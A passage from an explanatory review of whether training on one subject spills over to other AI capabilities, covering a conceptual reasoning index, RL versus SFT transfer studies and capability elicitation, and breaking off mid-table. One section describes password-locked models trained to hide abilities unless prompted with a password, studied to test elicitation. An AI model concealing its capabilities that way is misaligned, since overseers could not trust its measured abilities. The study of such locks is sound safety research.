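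Epoch AI discusses two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, each skill takes separate work, but developers pay for all of it because customers want models that do everything. Scores would rise together in both worlds. The Claude pattern slightly favours the contingent one, since Anthropic invested heavily in agentic coding and didn't get exceptional mathematical ability as a result.

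In a fully deep world, s would be close to 1 for every pair of skills, once gains are measured on a common scale, so a model that improved at philosophy would also improve at AI research. In a fully contingent world, s would be close to zero, but a developer could improve any skill it was willing to pay for. Which world is closer to the truth may well depend on the pair of skills.

Zhu withheld one benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other eleven, which gives a rough idea of how much the general factor misses. For four benchmarks modelled on paid work and tool use, a simple average of the others explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. This small improvement was statistically clear with linear methods but reversed with methods based on decision trees, which predicted less accurately overall. Some of the remaining 19% is noise, and some may be skill that the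 other tests don't measure.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

To tell the deep and contingent worlds apart, Epoch AI suggests checking whether an unusual skill also follows the general factor. Conceptual reasoning is a reasonable candidate, because no program can check its answers. Its measurement has also improved recently. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combine three benchmarks built by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Anthropic:

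| Benchmark | Weight | What the model does | Size | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | Rates arguments against a given position | 1,461 arguments | 85 |
| ACCoRD | 20% | States probabilities and preferences, which should be consistent | 567 constraints | 100 |
| DTBench | 20% | Answers multiple-choice questions in decision theory | 407 questions | about 100 |

LMCA uses ratings of how good an argument is, so it doesn't need correct answers to philosophical questions. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025), which describes a smaller, earlier version, includes an argument meant to derive an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and so he ought to marry Madeline. In one critique, the objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". That premise only reports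 what Aunt Dahlia believes, so three experts gave the critique an overall rating between 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The experts gave between 0.95 and 1 to a better critique, in which the objection is that the second premise endorses her moral beliefs by calling all her beliefs true.

Epoch AI explains that a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The estimated ceiling for this score is 85 because the experts disagree somewhat with each other. Given the weights, the ceiling for the whole index is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

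The other two benchmarks have firmer standards. ACCoRD checks, for example, that a model doesn't assign a higher probability to "A and B" than to A alone. This consistency is necessary for good reasoning but far from sufficient, since a model that assigned 50% to both would pass. DTBench's questions cover situations in which someone can predict the model's behaviour or the model interacts with near copies of itself.

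As of August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest conceptual reasoning score, 73.6 ± 2.1. Cooper and colleagues plot the scores of each company's most generally capable model at the time of release. These scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, so conceptual reasoning has at least improved alongside general capability.

Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were the top models of Anthropic, Meta and Google on many other benchmarks, but none was its company's best on this index. Fable 5 sometimes refused to answer and Opus 5 answered in its place, so Fable 5's score includes some of Opus 5's answers. The difference between the two models' scores is unlikely to come from DTBench, where Fable 5 answered 98% of the questions correctly.

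The 2026 announcement gives no correlation between the index and a general capability index. Such a correlation would be hard to interpret, because two measures that both rise steadily for two years will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. A correlation among models released within a few months of each other would be more informative.

In the 2025 paper, Cooper and colleagues compared about forty models on the earlier dataset and found that the models' ranking broadly matched their general capability, though they again gave no coefficient. Among the exceptions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) had an error of 0.290 on one measure of its ratings, lower than the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.319. They also warn that model-written critiques in the dataset were disproportionately weak, while the researchers' own long critiques were almost always strong, so a model could do fairly well by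 recognising writing style. If that skill improves with general capability, the link between general capability and conceptual reasoning will look stronger than it is.

In the same paper, Cooper and colleagues also tested models with and without "thinking", a mode in which they reason at length before they answer. They measured error by how often and how badly a model misordered pairs of critiques. Thinking lowered Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. Both changes are small compared with the uncertainty. They guess that developers train thinking mainly on mathematics and code, and that the benefits don't carry over to philosophy.

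If they are right, s for conceptual reasoning is close to zero when the target is mathematics. But turning thinking off doesn't undo the training, which may also have improved the model's short answers. Some comparisons avoid this problem by using separately trained models. For example, the thinking version of Qwen3-30B had an error of 0.138, and the ordinary version 0.139. Even so, both versions had been through post-training, and they may have differed in more than the amount of mathematics in their training.

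### From correlations to training effects

Models can show a strong general factor even when training can improve one capability without changing the others. Suppose fine-tuning raises model B's philosophy score in the invented table from 35 to 55 but leaves its mathematics and code scores unchanged, so s is zero for both. Adding the fine-tuned model to the table as a fifth row reduces the first component's share of the variance only from 97% to 93%. Someone who saw only the scores might wrongly conclude that philosophy can't improve alone.

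The gaps between models A, B, C and D could come from differences in computing power, data and training methods, and improving any of these tends to raise every score. Fine-tuning holds most of them fixed because the model is already pretrained. The correlation across models is therefore very weak evidence of how fine-tuning one model on a few thousand philosophy examples would change its scores, and finding out would take a controlled experiment.

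The leftover differences are also limited evidence for selective improvement, because two models with similar general capability can have different strengths without their developers having chosen them. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic probably gave Claude its profile on purpose, which is plausible, but an accident of Anthropic's training data could produce the same scores. A company that does choose a profile can also shape it at every stage of training, including pretraining, whereas a safety team with a finished model can only prompt or fine-tune it.

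Benchmark tables may also understate how uneven a model's capabilities can be, because they mostly contain models that companies released for general use. A company has little reason to release a model that is excellent at philosophy and useless at code. None of these studies would have included AlphaGo, which played Go better than any human but could do nothing else.

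## Experiments that train one domain and test the others

In a controlled experiment, a team trains one model on a single subject and gives it the same tests before and after. Most teams choose mathematics, where public problems are plentiful and answers are easy to check.

### Training on mathematics alone

Huan and colleagues trained copies of the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy with RL and two with SFT on a larger model's solutions. The larger model wrote one set of solutions after long reasoning and the other without it. The SFT copy that imitated long reasoning is the better comparison for the RL copy, because the two improved at mathematics by similar amounts. The average score on four mathematics tests rose from 27.7 for the base model to 53.8 for the RL copy and 49.8 for this SFT copy.

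The two copies differed much more outside mathematics. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the base model scored 29.7, the RL copy 40.6 and the SFT copy 21.9. The value of s for code is 10.9/26.2, or 0.42, under RL and −7.8/22.1, or −0.35, under SFT. SFT did not harm every skill outside mathematics, since both copies improved on graduate-level science questions, the RL copy by 15.1 points and the SFT copy by 13.3. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, the RL copy stayed level with the base model at about 70, while the SFT copy fell to 42.3.

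If MATH500 is the only measure of mathematics, s for code under RL is 0.40 in raw points. Converting both scores into capability with an S-shaped curve of equal steepness lowers s to 0.31.

Some of the loss under SFT seems to be a change in habit rather than ability. Huan and colleagues asked their models to write an email resigning from a job. In the RL model's answer, 14 tokens ranked differently in the base model's predictions, compared with 158 in the SFT model's answer. Many of those 158 were words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", from the long mathematical reasoning the SFT model had learned to imitate. A model that writes out this kind of reasoning before an email can fail a test of following instructions even if it could still write a good email.

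Their other measurements partly fit the idea that forgetting grows with distance from the base model. On the mathematics test, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.372 for the SFT copy that imitated short solutions and 0.084 for the RL copy. Shifts in internal representations fit the idea less well. On tests that need little reasoning, the representations of the RL copy and the long-reasoning SFT copy moved almost equally far (36.9 and 38.2), but the average score rose from 45.7 to 53.2 for the RL copy and fell to 21.1 for the SFT copy.

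Huan and colleagues also compared models that mostly came from other teams. On the tests that need little reasoning, all nine SFT models they list got worse, while five of the six RL models improved. Some of this difference may come from the starting models, because seven of the nine SFT models started from a model that its developers had already tuned to follow instructions, and none of the RL models did. A tuned model has more to lose on such tests than an untuned one, and less to gain. One pair avoids this problem because both models started from Qwen3-14B-Base and learned from the same broad set of questions. For that pair, the index of transfer to these tests was +38.9 under RL and −56.6 under SFT, so the training method does seem to matter.

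Averages can also hide which part of reasoning has changed. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sorted problems into five skills: calculation, enumeration (listing every case), simulation (tracing a process step by step), fact retrieval, and diagnostic checking (finding an error planted in a solution). The team includes Huan and tested the same kind of mathematics-trained models, with up to 14 billion parameters. RL kept the five skills fairly even in both mathematics and physics. SFT tended to produce a peak in calculation or checking and to push simulation and enumeration below the base model's level. The peak in checking may partly reflect style, since the scoring requires the model to point out the check explicitly and models trained on long reasoning do this constantly. SFT and RL changed a similar share of the parameters, so the number of weights changed can't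 explain the difference.

### Mathematics training from small models to large ones

A 14-billion-parameter model is small by current standards. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, covered a much wider range. They used RL to train Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 mathematics problems, and repeated each configuration three times. Within mathematics, the error on new problems followed

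log L = −k(N) log X + E(N), where k(N) = K / (1 + N₀/N)

L is the share of problems the model gets wrong, X is the amount of computing power or data, and N is the number of parameters. E(N) sets the starting level, and k(N) is the rate of learning, which approaches a limit K as models grow. A model with N₀ parameters learns at half the limiting rate. If k were 0.1, doubling the computing power would cut the error by about 7%.

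Larger models learned mathematics more efficiently, though the advantage shrank beyond 32 billion parameters. Very little of the improvement in mathematics carried over to other subjects. Scores rose only slightly on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and on SuperGPQA, a broad test of graduate-level knowledge. The larger models got worse at Zebra puzzles, where the solver works out who lives in which house from a list of clues.

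This is some of the best evidence for selective improvement, because the target gain was substantial and s stayed close to zero for code and science over a 144-fold range of model sizes. The loss on puzzles is harder to interpret because small models often score close to zero on Zebra puzzles. The decline may appear in larger models only because they had some ability to lose.

### The same problems, two base models

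Cheng and colleagues, whose theory of RL rests on the choice of strategies, reused the problems of Huan and colleagues in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base again and added Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters that had already been through instruction tuning. The Qwen runs are close to a replication:

| Test | Base (Huan) | RL (Huan) | SFT (Huan) | Base (Cheng) | RL (Cheng) | SFT (Cheng) |
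|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 75.5 | 87.4 | 87.7 |
| AIME 2024 (harder mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 14.3 | 33.1 | 63.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 29.4 | 35.3 | 18.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 42.4 | 47.3 | 56.1 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 54.3 | 66.1 | 61.8 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 66.2 | 59.6 | 22.0 |
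| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 35.8 | 29.1 | 0.0 |

Scores on Cheng and colleagues' four mathematics tests rose by an average of 12.1 points under RL and 26.4 under SFT. This makes s for code 0.49 under RL and −0.40 under SFT, close to the earlier values of 0.42 and −0.35.

RL also raised scores on tests of instruction following and hallucination in one study and lowered them in the other, even though both teams used the same algorithm and learning rate. The teams got very different scores for the same model before RL: 60.4 versus 75.5 on MATH500, and 10.7 versus 54.3 on ACPBench. Huan and colleagues' 55-point gain in planning shrinks to 12 points when the base model starts at 54.3, further evidence that most of the gain came from answering in the right format.

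Under RL, Qwen's and Gemma's scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the fourteen tests outside mathematics. Two of the eight are doubtful because at least one of the changes was smaller than a point, but the other six are clearer. For example, scores on GPQA science questions rose by 4.9 points in Qwen and fell by 2.2 in Gemma, while tool-use scores fell by 8.2 points in Qwen and rose by 9.3 in Gemma.

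But Gemma's average on the four mathematics tests rose by only 2.2 points, which makes s for tool use 9.3/2.2, or about 4.3. The ratio means little because the denominator is so small. Probably Gemma had already made most of the gains in mathematics that it could get from RL, and its other scores drifted for reasons that had little to do with mathematics. Gemma is still an important case, because a safety team would probably start from a finished model rather than a raw one.

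Both models also became worse at refusing harmful requests. Qwen's score on one refusal test fell from 74.0 to 66.3 under RL and to 24.5 under SFT. Refusal is a tendency rather than a capability, so s does not include it, but a team that trained a model for philosophy would have to check it.

SFT lowered ten of the fourteen scores in Qwen and all fourteen in Gemma. The teacher was a larger Qwen model, and Cheng and colleagues think its solutions suited the smaller Qwen better than Gemma. Some of the drops are too large for lost ability to be a plausible explanation. Both SFT models scored 0.0 on HaluEval, where guessing would do far better, and on a set of science questions. The science test cut off answers at 4,096 tokens, while training had allowed solutions of up to 16,384, so the models may often have run out of space before they reached an answer.

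### Training on other subjects

If mathematics is unusual, training on other subjects should give different results. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, built a dataset called Guru that covers mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. Simulation means predicting what a program will output without running it, and the logic problems include Zebra puzzles and abstract patterns on grids. They drew 3,000 examples from each subject and used RL to train Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on one subject at a time.

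Scores in mathematics, code and science improved when the model trained on other subjects, but scores in logic, simulation and tables improved little unless it trained on them directly. Results were very similar at both model sizes. Within mathematics and code, training on other subjects raised scores on easy tests much more than on the harder AIME and LiveCodeBench.

The Guru team suggests that pretraining explains the difference. Qwen2.5 was pretrained on a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so almost any RL could bring out skills it already had, whereas unfamiliar tasks required it to learn new ones. This is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the pretraining data. The unfamiliar tasks were also often the hardest, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty.

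The way the team chose its models probably hides some forgetting. From each run, the team kept the version with the best average score across all the tests, which favours versions saved before other skills start to decline.

The team also trained one model on all 18,000 examples. It did about as well on each subject as the models trained on that subject alone, and sometimes better. All six subjects could therefore improve together without training on one reducing the gains in another, at least at this scale.

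Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, asked a similar question about mathematics, code and puzzles, but tested both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B. They trained on mathematics using either competition-style problems or Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The base model's average score on two kinds of puzzle rose from 9.07 to 24.08 after training on the competition problems and to 21.13 after training on Countdown.

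Its average for code fell from 67.46 to 60.60 after training on the competition problems, and to 29.59 after the other mathematics training. The authors conclude that mathematics training harms coding, but the 60.60 average combines opposite results. The score on HumanEval rose from 70.1 to 82.0, while the score on MBPP, another set of short programming tasks, fell from 64.8 to 39.2. With the MATH500 gain of 19.6 points as the target, s is 0.61 on HumanEval and −1.31 on MBPP. Both tests ask for short programs in a similar style, so it is hard to believe that the model became both much better and much worse at the same skill.

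Code training lowered the MATH500 score of the base version of the model from 56.4 to 50.8 but raised that of the instruction-tuned version from 69.0 to 72.0. The researchers read the base model's answers and found that it had picked up rigid habits from the code data and often answered questions in other subjects in a form the marking program couldn't read.

### Logic puzzles and mathematics

Logic puzzles are well suited to training because a computer can generate any number of them and check every answer. Li and colleagues credit an earlier project, Logic-RL, with significant advances in deductive reasoning through this kind of training. Their experiment used 5,400 Knights-and-Knaves puzzles, in which the solver must work out which characters always tell the truth and which always lie.

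The base model's score on these puzzles rose by 76.4 points, from 17.9 to 94.3. Its MATH500 score rose by 12.0 points, from 56.4 to 68.4, so s for mathematics is 12.0/76.4, or 0.16. In the instruction-tuned model, the puzzle score rose by 89.0 points and MATH500 by 4.2, so s is 0.05. Both values are low, but a 12-point gain in mathematics from training on puzzles alone would matter to anyone who wanted mathematical ability to stay the same.

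That gain may have little to do with logic. The researchers also trained the base model on logic grids, on both kinds of puzzle together, and on Countdown. After each of these runs and the Knights-and-Knaves run, it scored between 67.2 and 69.0 on MATH500. The instruction-tuned model scored 69.0 with no RL. The simplest explanation is that each run taught the base model to lay out its reasoning and answer properly, which instruction tuning also teaches. If so, the instruction-tuned model's 4.2-point gain is a better estimate of what the puzzles contributed. Training on logic grids raised that model's score by only 0.4 points.

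Training on puzzles had no consistent effect on coding. The base model's HumanEval score fell from 70.1 to 60.4 after training on Knights-and-Knaves puzzles, but rose to 78.7 after training on both kinds of puzzle together.

### Agents and tool use

The experiments so far mostly used questions that a model answers in one go, whereas an agent sees the result of each action before choosing the next. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with RL in one of four text environments and tested it in the other three. The environments were an online shop, a household, a science laboratory and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player must push a box around a grid without getting it stuck.

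In early experiments, performance in the unseen environments fell as performance in the training environment rose, so the rest of the study is mainly about how to limit these losses. The choice of training environment made a large difference, but its similarity to the unseen environments was a poor predictor of performance in them. Household and laboratory tasks both involve picking up and using objects, yet training on Sokoban led to better laboratory performance than training on household tasks did.

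Liu and colleagues point to two properties of an environment instead. One is how much information the agent has to read at each step, and the other is how difficult it is to plan a successful series of actions. Their ratings were:

| Training environment | Information at each step | Planning difficulty | Performance elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | High |
| Science laboratory | 2,851 | 43.5 | High |
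| Online shop | 3,063 | 33.9 | Medium |
| Household | 1,572 | 42.0 | Low |

Neither property alone explains the ranking of the four environments. The shop has more information than the laboratory but ranked below it, and the household requires harder planning than the shop but ranked below it. Two properties together can explain almost any ranking of four items, so the correlation is weak evidence. A further experiment is more convincing because it changed only one of the two properties. When the researchers added small amounts of irrelevant text to what the agent saw, performance in other environments consistently improved.

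They also found that SFT before RL can protect some skills. The original model almost never succeeded in the laboratory, so they first trained one version with SFT on expert demonstrations from the laboratory, mixed with examples from the household and the shop. Skills in those three environments then stayed stable when RL trained the model on something else, but skills left out of the SFT fell sharply. Step-by-step reasoning during RL didn't improve performance on the trained task, but it preserved much more of the model's performance elsewhere.

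The evidence on tool use is more limited. It comes mainly from Qwen and Gemma, whose tool use changed in opposite directions after mathematics training. Some of Qwen's failures occurred because it did not stop after making a correct request.

### The results side by side

| Trained on | Tested on | Base model | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (RL) | Code | Qwen3-14B-Base | Up, 29.7 to 40.6 | Huan and colleagues |
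| Mathematics (SFT) | Code | Qwen3-14B-Base | Down, 29.7 to 21.9 | Huan and colleagues |
| Mathematics (RL) | Code and science | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 72B | Slightly up | Tan and colleagues |
| Mathematics (RL) | Zebra puzzles | Larger Qwen2.5 models | Down | Tan and colleagues |
| Mathematics (RL) | Science | Qwen3-14B-Base | Up, 42.4 to 47.3 | Cheng and colleagues |
| Mathematics (RL) | Science | Gemma-3-12B-IT | Down, 38.1 to 35.9 | Cheng and colleagues |
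| Mathematics (RL) | Tool use | Qwen3-14B-Base | Down, 30.9 to 22.7 | Cheng and colleagues |
| Mathematics (RL) | Tool use | Gemma-3-12B-IT | Up, 43.3 to 52.6 | Cheng and colleagues |
| Mathematics (RL) | Two kinds of puzzle | Qwen2.5-7B base | Up, 9.1 to 24.1 | Li and colleagues |
| Code (RL) | Mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B base | Down, 56.4 to 50.8 | Li and colleagues |
| Code (RL) | Mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Up, 69.0 to 72.0 | Li and colleagues |
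| Logic puzzles (RL) | Mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B base | Up, 56.4 to 68.4 | Li and colleagues |
| Other subjects (RL) | Logic, simulation, tables | Qwen2.5, 7B and 32B | Little change | The Guru team |
| One agent environment (RL) | Other environments | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Down in early experiments | Liu and colleagues |

Some disagreements in the table probably reflect differences in templates rather than capability. A template is the fixed wording around each question that specifies how the model should set out its answer. Li and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned model on Knights-and-Knaves with one template and tested it with three. Its MATH500 score was 73.2 with the training template, 3.2 with a plain one and 1.8 with the template that Qwen models normally use. When they started from the base model instead, the MBPP score ranged from 3.0 to 64.4 across templates. These swings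 are larger than almost any spillover in the table.

Format probably also explains why Li and colleagues found that training on mathematics helps with puzzles, while the Guru team found that it hardly does. Half of Li and colleagues' puzzle average is a Zebra test on which the base model scored 0.27. Every kind of training, including training on code, raised that score to between 18 and 35, and the instruction-tuned model scored 31.5 without any RL. Zebra puzzles account for about 70% of the rise in the puzzle average after training on competition mathematics and about 85% after training on Countdown. The Guru team took more care with format. It trained each model until its scores levelled off, used rewards that didn't depend on special markers, and checked the results on a larger model that follows instructions better. Its finding that logic gains little from other subjects is therefore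 more reliable.

### Which data, and how it is mixed

The Guru team compared training on an ordinary mix of mathematics problems with training on mostly harder ones. The harder problems improved the AIME score more, to 21.7 instead of 15.8, but left HumanEval at 73.1 instead of 82.3. This difference in difficulty may also explain why two other teams disagree about transfer from mathematics to code. Tan and colleagues, who found almost no transfer, used Guru problems that had been filtered for difficulty. Li and colleagues used competition problems without that filter, and their base model reached 82.0 on HumanEval. If so, a team could lower s for easy programming tasks by choosing harder mathematics problems, but going too far might cause forgetting. In the Guru experiment, the HumanEval score collapsed after about 100 steps on the harder problems.

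The effects of training on separate subjects also aren't additive. Li and colleagues found that mathematics training lowered the code average by 3.2 points and puzzle training raised it by 3.9, but training on both lowered it by 22.6. When they added code to either subject, the code average rose by more than 7 points. The value of s for one dataset is therefore a poor predictor of the effect of combining it with another. Including some data from a subject seems to preserve performance on it fairly reliably.

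Cheng and colleagues tried a smaller change, adding 5,000 programming problems to their 48,000 mathematics problems. Qwen's score on CodeContests, another measure of programming, was 30.2 with the added problems and 23.6 without them. Its AIME 2024 score was also higher, at 46.2 instead of 33.1. Learning to code may help with mathematics, but ordinary differences between runs may be just as large as this gain, since Huan and colleagues reached 55.7 with mathematics alone.

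### How far the base model and the method matter

The most consistent result in these studies is that RL did less damage than SFT, which held in both direct comparisons on Qwen3. The comparison by Huan and colleagues is stronger because the RL and SFT models learned similar amounts. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, SFT taught Qwen about twice as much mathematics as RL did, so some of the extra forgetting could be a result of learning more. SFT on long reasoning also changes how a model presents its answers, which exaggerates the losses on tests with strict formats. RL is still not selective in the sense that matters here, because the critics are worried about positive spillover, and RL's s for code was between 0.4 and 0.5.

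The starting model affects the result in at least two ways. First, a raw model can easily improve a lot in every subject because it hasn't yet learned how to answer questions. An instruction-tuned model has already made most of that improvement, so its remaining gains are better evidence about the skill itself. Second, companies train their models differently. Qwen and Gemma learned from different data, so the same mathematics problems may bring out a skill in one that the other lacks or already uses. Cheng and colleagues varied both factors at once by using an instruction-tuned Gemma model and a Qwen model without instruction tuning. A cleaner experiment would compare the base and tuned versions of both.

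Chance also affects the scores. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. Li and colleagues report scores of both 20.0 and 10.0 on it for what appears to be the same puzzle-trained model with the same template, a difference of three questions. Cheng and colleagues found that scores for code and planning fluctuated much more during training than scores for mathematics, and were harder to predict from the early part of a run. The value of s for code and planning can therefore depend on when a team stops training.

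### Small open models and the frontier

Nearly all of these models have between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, and most are from the Qwen family. Researchers choose them because anyone can download and retrain them at modest cost. The largest, Qwen2.5-72B, is far less capable than the best models of 2026, so the results may not apply to those models.

Spillover may be smaller there. A stronger model will already have made the big gains that come from learning to answer in the right form, and it is less likely to lack a basic skill that one subject could teach it for use in another. It may also forget less. In the survey by Huan and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on long reasoning had an index of −166 on tests that need little reasoning, while its 32-billion-parameter counterpart had −37. But Tan and colleagues saw losses on puzzles only in their larger models, and frontier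 companies run RL for much longer than any of these teams did.

The choice of subjects is an equally serious limit. Mathematics, code and puzzles all have answers that a program can check. None of these experiments trained a model on philosophy or forecasting, or measured the effect on AI research. LiveCodeBench is the closest substitute for AI research, but writing a short program to a clear specification is only a small part of that work, so an s of 0.4 for code could correspond to a much larger or smaller effect on the research that critics worry about.

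## Experiments on drawing out abilities a model already has

Some of the gains in these experiments probably came from abilities the base models already had but did not show on a plain prompt. Elicitation may be more selective than teaching because it needs a smaller change to the model, which is less likely to disturb anything else. But it may be less selective if whatever keeps one ability from showing also holds back others.

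Elicitation is hard to test on an ordinary model because nobody knows exactly what the model can do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding abilities on purpose.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The size of the hidden ability was the gap between the model's scores with and without the password. The team then fine-tuned this locked model without using the password and measured how much of the gap closed. They used different problems for hiding the ability, restoring it and testing it, so the model could not recover its score by memorising answers.

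The tasks included programming, competition mathematics, explaining bugs in programs, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. When the task called for a long answer, one good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred, perhaps because a single-letter answer contains much less information than a worked solution. Demonstration quality also mattered. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked model did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below its full ability, however many demonstrations it saw.

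The experiment that matters most for selectivity used 512 demonstrations from a single domain. Training on one area of mathematics fully restored performance in the others. When a model was locked on both programming and mathematics, training on one generally restored the other too. Results varied more across MMLU subjects, but training on one subject usually improved the others about as much as training on all of them. When gains are measured as a share of the hidden gap, s was often close to 1.

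Giving each domain its own password did not prevent this, but those locks were weaker to begin with. The models did too well without the password and not well enough with it, especially when the domains were hard to tell apart.

One objection is that a single mechanism may have controlled all the hidden skills. The locked model had learned a good way of answering and a bad one, and fine-tuning may only have had to turn off the bad one. Using separate passwords doesn't rule this out. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly suggest that the right answer in general may be more salient to the model than the right answer in a particular subject, such as biology.

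One of their checks supports the objection. They fine-tuned locked models on the weak model's own answers, which should have taught them nothing useful, and scores still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. But not just any training unlocked the models, since demonstrations from a domain that had never been part of the locking were not very effective.

*Narrow finetuning is different*, an essay on these experiments, adds that what a model learns from fine-tuning on narrow data may be unusually fragile. Greenblatt and colleagues had already tested this with small networks that had to apply simple functions in sequence. Networks that learned the lock from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as networks that learned it through fine-tuning. In a comment on the essay, one of the study's researchers guesses that the study's results for language models understate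 the data needed by a factor of 2 to 10, but not by more than 100.

Eliciting a naturally latent skill would probably still take little effort, but the improvement might not spread as widely to other skills. A model may argue poorly about philosophy because most of the philosophy it read was mediocre, and do poorly at AI research because it gives up too early. Fixing one of these problems wouldn't necessarily fix the other. But if the model does both badly because it imitates average writing on every subject, the same change would improve both.

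### How much a hundred parameters can change

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half the performance gap between a model and its fully fine-tuned version. It also reports that the share of the gap closed follows an S-shaped curve as the number of trained parameters grows, across domains, model sizes and model families.

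If each parameter takes 16 bits, a hundred of them hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, which is about two short sentences of plain text. That is too little to teach a model algebra, so the knowledge behind the improvement must already have been in the model.

A 200-byte change can affect many skills or only a few. That is enough space for "Work through the problem and check the result", which would help with mathematics, code and much else, or for "If the question is about ethics, define the terms first", which would help with very little besides ethics. A limit on the number of parameters therefore restricts how much training can teach, but is almost no guide to how many skills it will affect.

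A hundred parameters chosen at random from billions are unlikely to belong to a part of the network that serves only the target skill. Training them is more likely to work by slightly changing computations that many tasks use. A team could check this by training a hundred parameters on one task and testing the model on others, then repeating the experiment with a different training task.

### Training on a single problem

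Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, used RL to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, repeatedly on a single problem, with 1,024 attempts at each step. Its score on MATH500 rose from 36.0 to 73.6. Training on 1,209 problems produced the same score.

One of the problems that worked well was to calculate the speed of the wind from the pressure on a sail. The base model was already reliable at every step except the last, a cube root. The answer key was also slightly wrong, giving 12.8 where 12.7 is closer. The model can't have learned much mathematics from this problem.

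The effect on different areas of mathematics shows how little the subject of the problem mattered:

| Training data | Algebra | Geometry | Number theory | Precalculus | All of MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 39.0 | 24.2 | 33.9 | 36.0 |
| One geometry problem | 89.5 | 63.4 | 83.9 | 66.1 | 74.4 |
| One number theory problem | 75.8 | 56.1 | 66.1 | 50.0 | 64.0 |
| One precalculus problem | 84.7 | 58.5 | 82.3 | 62.5 | 71.8 |
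| 1,209 mixed problems | 91.9 | 58.5 | 85.5 | 67.9 | 75.2 |

Training on one geometry problem raised the geometry score by 24.4 points and the number theory score by 59.7, about 2.4 times as much (s ≈ 2.4). Geometry questions may be harder to improve on, since training on the mixed problems produced much the same pattern. Training on one geometry problem therefore had nearly the same effect as general training in mathematics. Training on the precalculus problem raised the number theory score more than training on the number theory problem did.

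Outside mathematics, the effect was much smaller. Wang and colleagues tested the models on ARC, a set of school science questions with an easy and a hard version. After training on the geometry problem, the easy score rose from 48.0 to 55.8 and the hard score from 30.2 to 33.4. With the MATH500 gain of 37.6 points as the target, s is about 0.21 for the easy version and 0.09 for the hard one. In this case, elicitation with a single problem produced more positive spillover than ordinary training on the 1,209 problems, which lowered the easy score to 42.2 (s of about −0.15).

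Wang and colleagues also ran a version of the training that did not reward correct answers and kept only a term that encourages varied output. The MATH500 score still rose by 27.4 points, almost three quarters of the full gain. They attribute a large part of the improvement, whether from training on one problem or many, to fixing the format of the answers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been through instruction tuning, gained only 5.0 points on MATH500 from the sail problem. The improvement across many areas of mathematics is therefore partly due to better formatting.

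*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), which aimed for broad rather than selective improvement, reports that RL on one carefully chosen mathematics problem also improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology, and that an artificial problem combining several disciplines worked better than any natural one. Someone who wanted a narrow effect could presumably choose a problem for that purpose, but the results of Wang and colleagues suggest that the problem's subject would be a poor guide to which abilities would improve.

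### Pass@N

If RL on one problem can do so much, larger RL runs may also be mostly elicitation. A common way to investigate this is to give the base model many attempts. Pass@N is the share of problems for which at least one of N sampled answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose a test has two problems, and RL makes the model much better at A but worse at B:

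| | One attempt, before RL | One attempt, after RL | 256 attempts, before RL | 256 attempts, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
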